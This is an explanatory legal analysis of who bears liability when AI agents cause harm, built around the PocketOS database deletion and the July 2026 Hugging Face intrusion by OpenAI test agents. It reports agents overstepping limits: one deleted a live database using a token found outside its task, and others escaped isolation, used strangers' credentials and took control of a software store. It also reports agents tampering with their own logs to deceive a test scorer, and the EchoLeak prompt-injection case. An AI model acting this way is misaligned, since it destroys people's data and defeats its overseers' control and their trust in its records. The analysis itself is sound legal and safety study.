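# Who is liable when an AI agent's failure cannot be traced to the vendor, the model or an attacker

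## What makes an agent's failure untraceable, and who must prove what

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, deleting files, buying goods or running code, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. When one of those actions injures a person or destroys something valuable, tort (the law of civil wrongs), product liability, contract and insurance determine who pays. All four depend heavily on what caused the harm, so a claimant normally has to show what went wrong before anyone owes money. With an agent, the claimant may be unable to do so, because several companies contribute to each action, outsiders can interfere with it, and the records that would distinguish one cause from another may not exist.

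The reference point for English law is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The taskforce is an expert group chaired by the master of the rolls, a senior judge. Its statement covers only harm that nobody intended. It binds no court, though the law firm Mishcon de Reya predicts in *AI and liability* (2026) that judges will consider it. In the taskforce's view, an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue the agent. Nor can anyone be vicariously liable for it, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs. A person, a company or an insurer must bear the loss, or it stays with the victim.

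### The chain behind an agent

The model developer is the company that trained the model the agent runs on. The vendor sells the agent as a product. One company can do both, but Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, found that vendors mostly use outside models or derive their own from open-source projects. The vendor then adds mostly scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's inputs, passes its outputs to tools such as a browser or database, and filters out material that looks dangerous. An infrastructure provider rents out the servers or hosts the data the agent works on. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access to systems.

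An outsider can also contribute to an agent's failure. Agents read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, who can plant text that the agents then obey. This text is called an injected instruction.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts still more parties, including the suppliers of data and tools and the human supervisor who approves the last step. It observes that the supervisor is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory or retrieval component that caused the error is not. A deployer and a vendor can agree by contract who reimburses whom, but the person harmed often isn't a party to that contract and has to rely on tort or product liability.

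### Four gaps in knowledge

"Untraceable" can mean four different things, and a case may have one of these gaps without the others.

**Nobody knows whose agent it was.** *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence is split between the victim and the company that hosts the model. The victim sees the agent's actions, the accounts it used and the network traffic. The host sees the calls to the model and the customer account behind each call, but not what the agent went on to do. Neither set of evidence alone identifies the deployer (the paper uses "operator"). If a badly configured price-monitoring agent overwhelms a stranger's website, the website's owner can see the traffic but can't link it to a customer account. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies'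 separate investigations connected.

Chocron and colleagues concede that ordinary investigation can solve individual cases of this kind, but they worry about the number of cases. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points to a deeper cause, which is that current agents lack verifiable identity and reliable authentication. Better records would solve most of this problem, as long as the model's host keeps logs (time-stamped records of what an agent received, decided and did) and somebody can find the right session in them. The exception is an agent whose deployer runs the model on its own machines, because then no outside company holds a log.

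**The parties are known, but not whose contribution was decisive.** Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, describe an agent with several add-on skills, each of which passed its own safety review, and which together produced a breach of regulations. They propose to measure a party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

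contribution = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, given the same events with that party's decisions neutralised)

The formula shows that "decisive" does not always single out one party. If a model misreads a date and the vendor's software lacks a check that would have caught the mistake, removing either fault prevents the harm, so each party scores 1. If there are instead two faults that would each have caused the harm alone, removing one does not prevent it, so both parties score 0. In either case, a perfect log would record both faults but would not settle how to divide the damages.

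Records therefore narrow this gap without closing it. Hu and colleagues call their measure a theoretical anchor, which investigators would have to estimate from execution traces, replays and controlled removal of components. They find existing records too coarse for this because the records were designed around the failure of single components. Even full access to a system may not be enough to isolate a cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have done the damage in combination, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) also calls it exceedingly difficult, if not impossible, to separate what the user contributed from what the system did.

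**Nobody can reproduce or explain the model's behaviour.** Gabison and Xian point out that the same prompt can produce different behaviour on different trials. To re-create an incident, investigators need the exact version of the model, its settings (including the random seed and the "temperature", which controls how much its outputs vary), its complete inputs, and the state of the tools it was using, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Keeping records of these details makes it possible to re-create the incident, provided the developer has also kept the old model.

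It is harder to explain why an agent acted as it did. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can preserve it, but Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Experiments can help. An expert who re-runs the agent a hundred times and sees the same failure in three of the runs has good evidence that the model *can* fail in that way. The experiment does not establish whether the model did so on the day in question, and no policy for retaining records can establish that either.

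**An injected instruction and an agent's own error can look identical from outside.** In either case, the agent sent the file or cancelled the order. A log makes the largest difference here, because the planted text has to pass through the agent's inputs and a complete record would contain it. Even then, some doubt can remain. Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues established that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to filter out the email, but they could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden text as hostile or had recognised it and complied anyway. A leak would therefore involve both a weakness in the product and an outsider's interference.

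According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the UK taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of an AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the firm should have prevented the misuse. But the same firm could be liable for what the AI did autonomously, unless that was unforeseeable.

AI companies largely decide how long this evidence is kept. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Many injuries come to light more than 30 days after the event, when records kept for the default period may already be gone.

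English courts can hold a missing record against the party that should have kept it. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, a barrister's summary of the taskforce's statement, distinguishes doubt caused by evidence that somebody destroyed, altered or never gathered from doubt caused by the opacity of AI itself. On missing evidence, he cites *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), under which a court views the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically if the defendant's own breach of duty made proof difficult. The taskforce suggests that this could apply to a software developer that should have recorded certain inputs but did not. Nobody is to blame for AI's opacity in this way, but judges have occasionally relaxed the test of causation itself for scientific uncertainty of that kind.

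### Burden, standard and causation

The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact stays unproved. In most civil claims, the claimant carries it. The standard of proof is how probable a fact must be for a court to treat it as proved. For civil claims in common-law countries such as England and the United States, the fact must be more likely true than not.

The House of Lords' decision in *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985) shows how the two rules interact. An old and run-down cargo ship took in water through a hole in her side and sank in calm seas off Algeria. Her owners, who were insured against "perils of the sea", blamed a collision with a submarine. The insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought a submarine extremely improbable, but he accepted that explanation because he had ruled out the insurers' theory of how the plating wore through. The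 House of Lords reversed him, holding that a judge need not choose between two unconvincing explanations. He can find that the cause remains in doubt, in which case the side with the burden of proof loses. The wreck lay too deep for a diver to examine the hole, so the court was in much the same position as one deciding a case about an agent without its logs.

In *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), the Court of Appeal considered a fire at a recycling centre with three candidate causes: a cigarette end, an arcing electric cable and arson. The trial judge reasoned that if the alternatives were very much less likely, the cigarette became "in law" the probable cause. The appeal judges held that no such rule exists. Eliminating the alternatives may well persuade a court, but the court must still ask whether the remaining explanation is more likely true than not. They thought the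 cigarette explanation met that test, so the electrician's insurer still lost. Lord Justice Toulson added that a past event either happened or did not, and that in his view "to express the probability of some event having happened in percentage terms is illusory".

Several civil-law countries set a stricter standard, at least formally. Cross Channel Lawyers' *Standard of proof in German civil litigation* explains that section 286 of the German code of civil procedure requires a judge to be fully convinced that a fact is true. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1970 that mere probability is not enough. Section 287 relaxes this standard for whether damage occurred and how much. Some comparative lawyers believe the contrast with the common law is more one of wording than of substance. The dispute hardly matters for an explanation that is less than 50% likely to be true, since it fails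 under either standard.

The claimant must prove to that standard, among other things, that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act or defect (but-for causation). Mishcon de Reya describes a limited exception in English law for cases where several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, though no one contribution was necessary or sufficient. It may then be enough that a party "materially contributed" to the harm. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why this exception could not extend to AI. But the claimant still has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the party contributed something, and the exception does not obviously cover cases with rival explanations of which only one is true.

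The taskforce considers the problems of proof that AI creates "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. It also warned, as the Law Gazette reported, of possible "liability gaps" where autonomous systems make the decisions. These positions are compatible because a court can apply existing rules to an agent without difficulty, and claimants can still lose because they cannot prove the facts.

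### Fault, defect and presumptions

In a negligence claim, the claimant must also show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable for a defect or an activity without proof of carelessness. According to Gabison and Xian, product liability in the US is usually strict, though claims over a faulty design can come closer to an inquiry into the defendant's care, and claims for harm from a service usually require proof of negligence. Software has features of both a product and a service, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts it, including AI, as a product.

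Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that a company tested its model carelessly. But strict liability alone still requires the victim to prove that a defect existed and caused the injury, and the evidence for both is lost when the logs are lost.

Legislators and courts can instead shift the burden of proof, for example through a rebuttable presumption, a fact the court takes as true until the other side disproves it. The European e-Justice Portal lists examples of shifted burdens in German law. A manufacturer has to prove that it met its duties to organise production properly, instruct users and monitor its products. Someone who breaches a special contractual duty to inform or advise has to prove that the damage would have occurred even with proper advice, so the party in breach bears the uncertainty about causation.

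### Proof under an insurance policy

An insurance policy has a coverage trigger, which is the event that must occur before the insurer pays, and exclusions, which remove certain losses from the cover. Usually the insured must prove the trigger and the insurer must prove the exclusion. The owners of the *Popi M* lost because they failed to prove the trigger, a peril of the sea. The underwriters did not have to prove wear and tear or any other cause.

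When a log is missing, the outcome of a claim can depend as much on how the insurance policy is worded as on what happened. If the policy covers only attacks by outsiders, a policyholder who cannot prove an attack receives nothing. If a broader policy covers all accidental loss but excludes attacks by outsiders, the insurer has to pay unless it can prove an attack.

### The pharmacy example

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy uses an agent to manage prescriptions. One company developed the model, and another, the vendor, sells the agent. The agent wrongly cancels a patient's prescription, and the patient goes without the medicine and suffers an injury valued at €200,000. Everybody knows whose agent it was, but the logs that would have shown the cause are gone, and it is unclear who should have kept them. From the remaining evidence, experts put the probability of an error by the model at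 45%, of a fault in the vendor's software at 30%, and of an injected instruction at 25%.

Model error is the most likely explanation at 45%, followed by the vendor's software at 30% and an injected instruction at 25%. Because none of them passes 50%, even model error is probably not the cause.

The combined chance that the fault lay in either the model or the vendor's software is 75%, so the agent most likely failed without an attacker's help. If the vendor had trained its own model, there would be a 75% chance that the fault lay with that one company. Whether a claimant may add the figures together depends on what the claimant has to prove, and against whom.

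The figures are also neater than real evidence would be. They add up to 100% only if exactly one of the three things happened, but an injected instruction and a weak filter can be parts of one failure, as EchoLeak shows. Lord Justice Toulson would have objected to using such figures at all, so they are best read as shorthand for how strongly the expert evidence supports each explanation. None of the three explanations includes the pharmacy, although it chose the agent, gave it access to the prescriptions and was the only business in the chain that the patient had ever dealt with.

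## The PocketOS database deletion and the contracts behind it

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database in nine seconds. PocketOS and Railway, the infrastructure provider that hosted the data, agree on the sequence of events, and neither blamed an outsider. The dispute is over how much of the loss each of four companies caused: PocketOS, which deployed the agent; Anysphere, the vendor of the tool, Cursor; Anthropic, which developed the model, Claude Opus 4.6; and Railway.

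### What happened

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. This required an API token, a kind of password that lets software send commands to Railway, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its user to delete stored data. Railway's system carried out the agent's single command without asking for confirmation, deleting the live data and the backups in the same volume.

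Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the incident to "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday. Crane places it on 24 April, the day after a Railway announcement, and Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the same date.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. PocketOS restored it and began to rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database but were still in the payment system, which kept billing them. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, describes a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's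 post 30 hours is how long Railway had gone without telling him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records.

Railway did recover the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a reply on the company's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. He conceded that deleting a volume through the API took effect at once, while customers who did so in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. He also conceded that when a customer created a token, Railway did not make it obvious how much access each type gave.

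### Whose fault it was

Crane blamed the incident on Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and put off the question of the model's responsibility. He noted that Cursor's documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" and that a Cursor employee had acknowledged a critical bug in a similar safeguard in December 2025. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had "skipped past" Railway's existing protections, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* described his post as an apparent admission of some culpability. The Hackread report includes no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

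Outsiders also faulted PocketOS. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, asked in the Hackread report why anyone had given an agent such credentials "without a circuit breaker". Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames the loss on a decision to give the agent access to the live system. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision, because the agent found a token whose powers PocketOS did not know about. Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens existed. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab listed tokens limited to one workspace or project and said that the right one had existed. If Abdelwahab is correct, PocketOS picked the wrong token from options that Railway had designed badly, and both companies contributed to the mistake.

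In the PocketOS case, the parties are known, but it is unclear whose contribution was decisive. If PocketOS had not left the token in a file, the agent could not have used it. A token with narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion, and so would a working guardrail in Cursor. A different model might have paused for confirmation. If the API had delayed deletions by 48 hours, PocketOS could have undone the damage the same afternoon. On Hu and colleagues' measure of causal contribution, nearly every party scores close to 1.

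### The agent's confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied, "I violated every principle I was given," and said it had guessed instead of verifying, run a destructive action that nobody requested, and not read Railway's documentation. Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing".

The agent's confession carries less weight than a person's would, because a language model does not remember the act and has nothing to lose by admitting it. The agent wrote its answer after the deletion, from the text of the session, in reply to a question that invited an admission. Ezell and colleagues caution that an agent's written reasoning may not match the process behind its action, and this applies with more force to an explanation written afterwards. The agent wrote, for instance, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.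 That may be true, but only a record from before the deletion could support it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of the details for much the same reason.

The confession also overstates the breach. The rule the agent quoted forbids destructive "git commands", which are commands to the software that tracks changes to code. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, so it did not break that rule as worded. Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds* quotes the rule without the word "git", which makes the breach look clear. In a lawsuit, that word could shift blame from one company to another. The fault looks like the model's if it ignored a rule that covered the deletion, but if no rule did, the fault lies at least partly with whoever wrote the rules,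 which could be Cursor or PocketOS.

An investigator would learn more from the transcript of the session, the instructions the model received and Railway's record of the command. The investigator could also re-run the task on a copy of the system, with other models and with Cursor's safeguards on and off, to see how often each combination fails.

### What the contracts provide

Contract law can settle much of this dispute even if no one knows who contributed what. Software companies' standard terms usually disclaim warranties (the supplier does not promise that the product works), exclude liability for certain kinds of loss, and cap the rest. They may also include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other.

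The Cursor terms that apply are those in force on 24 April, which dated from 13 January 2026 according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives online contracts. Under those terms, users who switched on the feature that runs code without review assumed all risk. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026) records that in August Cursor replaced arbitration with lawsuits in two Texas counties. It does not list the liability cap among the key clauses affected, so today's cap is probably the one that applied in April.

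Cursor's *Terms of Service* provide the product "as is". Under a term added in June 2025, the user bears all risks of relying on the AI's suggestions (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*). Another clause applies only to users who enable automatic code execution. Those users accept its risks, including data loss, and are responsible for safeguards and monitoring. The agent acted without anyone's approval, which suggests that PocketOS had enabled the feature. If the agent instead ran the command despite a setting that required approval, Cursor could not rely on this clause.

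Companies that sign Cursor's *Master Services Agreement* get slightly more protection, through a warranty that the product will perform "substantially in accordance with the Documentation". Crane quotes documentation describing guardrails that "can stop" tool calls that would destroy a live system. PocketOS could argue that the guardrails failed to do this, and Cursor could answer that "can stop" doesn't promise they always will. The agreement also excludes liability for lost data, whether the loss is direct or indirect.

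Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), last updated in January, makes the customer responsible for backups and warns against using Railway as the only place where data is stored. It excludes Railway's liability for data loss, data recovery and lost revenue. The customer is also responsible for every use of the service that results from its access, which would include a command sent with the customer's own token. Railway's *Terms of Service*, its standard contract, also cap damages and disclaim warranties.

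PocketOS probably had no contract with Anthropic, because it used Claude through Cursor. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in a version ConductAtlas dates to June 2025, are written for companies that buy directly. They leave the customer to decide where a human should review the model's output, and their liability cap covers negligence and strict product liability claims. Cursor could try to recover a loss from Anthropic, but Cursor's own terms leave it with very little loss to recover.

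The three suppliers' indemnities protect customers against claims that the product infringes intellectual property, but not against claims over what an agent does. But if a car rental firm sued Railway and a court traced the claim to PocketOS's negligence, PocketOS would have to cover Railway's losses under the enterprise agreement, and the cap does not limit that obligation.

### What PocketOS could recover

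Crane did not say which plans PocketOS paid for or what the incident cost, so the loss and the Cursor fee used here are invented. Suppose PocketOS lost $250,000, including compensation to its own customers, and had been paying Cursor $200 a month. Suppose also that it paid Railway $10,000, the base price of the 12-month contract in Railway's *AWS Marketplace* listing.

| Contract | Cap | Most PocketOS could recover | What lifts the cap |
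|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, standard terms | Fees paid in the past 6 months, or $100 if that is more | $1,200 | No exception for gross negligence |
| Cursor, business agreement | Fees paid in the past 12 months | $2,400 | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Railway, enterprise agreement | Fees paid in the past 12 months | $10,000 | Fraud, gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | Fees paid to Anthropic in the past 12 months | Nothing, without a contract | Intellectual-property indemnity only |

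Even if PocketOS won the maximum from both Cursor and Railway, it would recover $11,200 or $12,400, less than 5% of its loss. To recover the full $250,000 under Cursor's standard terms alone, it would have had to pay Cursor about $41,700 a month.

The caps are also optimistic, because they apply only to losses that the contracts don't exclude, and Railway's agreement excludes nearly everything PocketOS lost. A customer can claim a credit for downtime. Thirty hours of downtime in April would leave availability at 95.8%, for which the credit is 25% of one month's fee, or about $208. But Railway's service executed a valid command and did not go down in the ordinary sense.

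PocketOS might get around these limits by proving gross negligence, but the two suppliers' business contracts treat it differently. Cursor's removes the cap but not the exclusion of lost data, so proving gross negligence might gain PocketOS little. Railway's removes both. In California, whose law governs Railway's enterprise agreement, gross negligence means an extreme departure from ordinary care. PocketOS could point to *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum. On 13 April, eleven days before the incident, another customer had lost a volume, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. Railway therefore knew of the danger. But the employee was quoting Railway's public documentation, and it is hard to portray a company as wholly indifferent to a risk it publicly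 warns about.

### Why PocketOS cannot simply sue for negligence

A cap written to cover tort claims also limits negligence suits between the parties to the contract. PocketOS has no contract with Anthropic, so it might prefer to sue Anthropic in negligence, where no cap would apply. That claim would be subject to the economic loss rule, which generally bars recovery in negligence for financial loss that does not result from personal injury or property damage.

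In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks. The Court of Appeal awarded the owner £368 for the metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It refused £1,767 for the lost profit on four further melts that the factory could not carry out while the power was off. The contractor's carelessness had caused that loss too, but it did not result from physical damage to the owner's property.

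Courts give two main reasons for the rule. First, one careless act can cause financial losses to an enormous number of people, as when a cable is severed or a data centre fails, and liability to all of them would have no sensible limit. Second, businesses can divide financial risks by contract, and a judge who allowed a negligence claim for the same loss would undo their bargain. The US Supreme Court relied on the second reason in *East River Steamship v Transamerica Delaval* (1986), where defective turbines had damaged only themselves. The ships' charterers could claim only under whatever warranties they had.

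The rule has exceptions, which vary between jurisdictions. In *J'Aire v Gregory* (1979), the Supreme Court of California allowed a restaurant to sue a builder for business lost because of the builder's delays, although the contract was with the restaurant's landlord. The builder could foresee exactly who would suffer. But in 2019 the same court refused to compensate businesses that had lost trade because of a gas leak near Los Angeles. PocketOS would have to argue that it resembles the restaurant more than the businesses near the leak. Anthropic could reply that it has a very large number of users and knew nothing about PocketOS.

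PocketOS could also argue that deleting a database damages property. Courts have disagreed about whether losing data counts as property damage, mostly in disputes over insurance policies. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona treated lost programming as physical damage, but in 2003 a federal appeals court held that damage to software and data was not damage to tangible property. The argument became even weaker once Railway had restored everything, because the remaining harm was mainly lost time and business.

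For a business, the contract usually determines who bears the loss. The EU's new product liability rules would not help a company in PocketOS's position, because they exclude purely business losses, and a cyber insurance policy written to cover intrusions may not pay either.

### PocketOS's own customers

The car rental firms had no contract with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway. The economic loss rule would be an obstacle to any negligence claim against those companies, so the firms would most naturally sue PocketOS. They might not have to show that PocketOS was careless. If it promised to keep their records available and failed to do so, it broke the contract, whoever caused the failure.

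*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that a deployer gains little by blaming its software. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to another page of the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew at full price and then applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

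Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the submission remarkable. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had not told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. The tribunal did not need to know, because its reasoning would have been the same whether the airline, a supplier or a model had produced the error.

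Moffatt's claim was for a form of negligence, and it succeeded even though the loss was purely financial, because the economic loss rule makes an exception for careless statements by someone on whom the claimant reasonably relies. That exception suits a chatbot that gives advice but not an agent that deletes a database and tells the customers nothing, so the rental firms would need to base their claim on their contract.

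The tribunal hears minor claims, and its rulings do not bind other courts. Air Canada also hinted at a defence based on its conditions of carriage but did not submit the relevant part. A better-prepared deployer would submit its contract, which would very likely cap its liability. In an automated count, ConductAtlas' *Aggregate liability cap at twelve months fees paid* found this type of clause on 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks. If PocketOS capped its liability at twelve months' fees, a rental firm paying it $300 a month could recover at most $3,600, and much of the loss would fall on PocketOS's customers.

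Passing the loss on to consumers is harder. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that a contract dividing risk between a business and its vendor does not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer by the party that controlled the agent. It also points to a California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, which bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were careful or that somebody else was at fault.

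In the pharmacy example, the patient signed none of the contracts and suffered a physical injury, so neither a liability cap nor the economic loss rule blocks the patient's claim. Both can limit what the pharmacy then recovers from the vendor. Suppose a court orders the pharmacy to pay the €200,000, and its contract limits the vendor's liability to twelve months of fees at €500 a month. The pharmacy recovers at most €6,000 and bears at least €194,000, even if a perfect log proves that the vendor's software was at fault.

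### The argument over caps

Cursor's terms state that the company would not offer its product without the limits on its liability, and there is a serious economic reason for this. A hypothetical vendor with 10,000 customers who each pay $2,400 a year would take in $24 million a year. If one customer in a thousand lost $250,000 every year, full compensation would cost $2.5 million a year, which the vendor could cover by raising prices by about a tenth. But the customers all use the same few models. If a faulty update made agents destructive and a tenth of the customers suffered such a loss in the same week, compensation would cost $250 million, more than ten years of revenue. Insurers avoid such risks because the losses arrive together instead of averaging out. Without a cap, the vendor might have to withdraw the product or sell it only to companies that can afford a much higher price.

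The customer also knows better than the vendor what an agent could damage. Cursor cannot tell whether the files on a user's machine give access to a hobby project or to the records of a car rental business, but PocketOS could. An independent, up-to-date backup would have prevented most of the harm at little cost.

But the caps put the least liability on the companies with the most control. Only Anthropic could retrain the model, and only Cursor could repair its guardrails. Railway could protect all its customers by adding a delay to the API, and did so within days. PocketOS could have been more careful, but it could do none of these things, and under the contracts it bears at least 95% of the loss in the example above. A cap tied to fees also doesn't depend on how dangerous the product is. The vendor's maximum liability to a customer is the same whether its agent can only suggest code or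 can delete a company's records.

Railway changed its API without a court order, which defenders of caps can cite as evidence that suppliers act to protect their reputations. But the change came only after Crane's post, which Notebookcheck reports had 6.5 million views, and most customers who lose data can't reach that many people. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April got only an explanation of the documentation.

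The risk of catastrophic losses justifies capping a vendor's liability, but not at a few months' fees. A higher limit would still protect the vendor from ruin while giving it a reason to spend money on safeguards. Large buyers often negotiate a separate, higher limit for lost data, and Frankfurt Kurnit notes that a deployer can ask its vendor for an indemnity against unauthorised actions by the agent. But a small company that accepts standard terms on a website cannot negotiate these protections.

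## The Hugging Face intrusion and claims against AI companies

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could see what they did on its servers but could not tell who was running them. PocketOS, by contrast, knew whose agent had deleted its data.

The models that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. In its technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI says it was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would show the models' full ability. The tests were supposed to run in isolation. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product, played a smaller part.

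### How the two companies found the link

The sequence below combines OpenAI's report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents get into parts of its live systems | Doesn't know what its agents are doing |
| 16 | Discloses an intrusion by an AI agent, without naming an author | Learns of the intrusion from the disclosure |
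| 17 | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | Still investigating | Receives an internal alert about test agents, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and contacts the company |
| 21 | Has a name for the intruder | Discloses its agents' role publicly |

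Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events, and it used an AI model to work out from them what the intruder had done and when, which credentials it had touched and which actions were decoys. It ran an open-weight model on its own machines for this, because the commercial models it tried first had safety filters that blocked requests containing real attack commands. Neither the logs nor the analysis identified the intruder. On 16 July Hugging Face was considering whether it was a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open-weight model without safeguards. The model that carried out most of the intrusion was neither. A judge who felt obliged to pick the likelier of the two would have been wrong either way, which is a good argument for the rule in the *Popi M* case that a judge may leave the cause in doubt.

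Hugging Face's evidence also contained the hostname of an OpenAI server. That was a strong clue, but an outsider who had taken over the server would have left the same trace.

OpenAI had the other half of the evidence, the agents' transcripts, which included their written reasoning. It later gave about 1,300 of them to METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that research AI risks. But as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. Even the alert of 19 July was partly luck. It came about because agents had also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, in activity that played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Without those attacks, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn that its agents were involved.

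On 20 July the credentials, the hostname and an account with a third company where the agents had stored material all matched. Each match could have had an innocent explanation, but together they made one unlikely. Researchers are now testing methods for tracing an agent to the customer account behind it, but these would have found no customer here because OpenAI was running its own model.

The transcripts have a weakness as evidence. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions to deceive the program that scored the tests. A court would want to compare such transcripts with records the agents could not access.

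### From an unknown attacker to a named company

On 17 July Hugging Face had no identified defendant to sue. In California a claimant can file against an unnamed "Doe" defendant and ask the court to order other companies to hand over records. Here the most obvious lead was the account with the third company, but it belonged to a bystander and the agents had used it. That day Hugging Face was more likely to be a defendant than a claimant. *When AI goes rogue*, a legal question-and-answer article published by the Independent Tribune in August, lists customers whose data is exposed in a breach among those who might sue. OpenAI, as one such customer, was asking about its data.

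By 22 July, Hugging Face had a potential defendant, OpenAI, that had publicly acknowledged its agents' role in the intrusion. But-for causation was no longer much of a problem, because the intrusion would not have happened without OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had also developed the model, deployed the agents and run the test environment, so a court would not have to divide the blame among a chain of suppliers, as it would for PocketOS.

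The intrusion had looked like a deliberate attack, but it turned out to come from a company that had not wanted it to happen. Hugging Face could now prove which company the intrusion came from much more easily than it could prove that the company was at fault.

### Negligence and the warning signs

For a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and so caused a loss that the law compensates. It would not have to show intent. The duty comes from California's Civil Code, which, according to the California Legislature's analysis of AB 316, makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care in managing their property.

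Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the harm depends on what it knew, or should have found out, before 11 July. Its report lists a good deal:

- In May, agents began leaving one another messages in a shared software store, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour at about that time.
- Also in May, agents in other runs used strangers' access tokens on Hugging Face itself. OpenAI has found no evidence that the most serious of these episodes was connected with July.
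- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop.
- On 5 July responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of the software store. OpenAI took it offline and tightened its settings.
- On 7 July the tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

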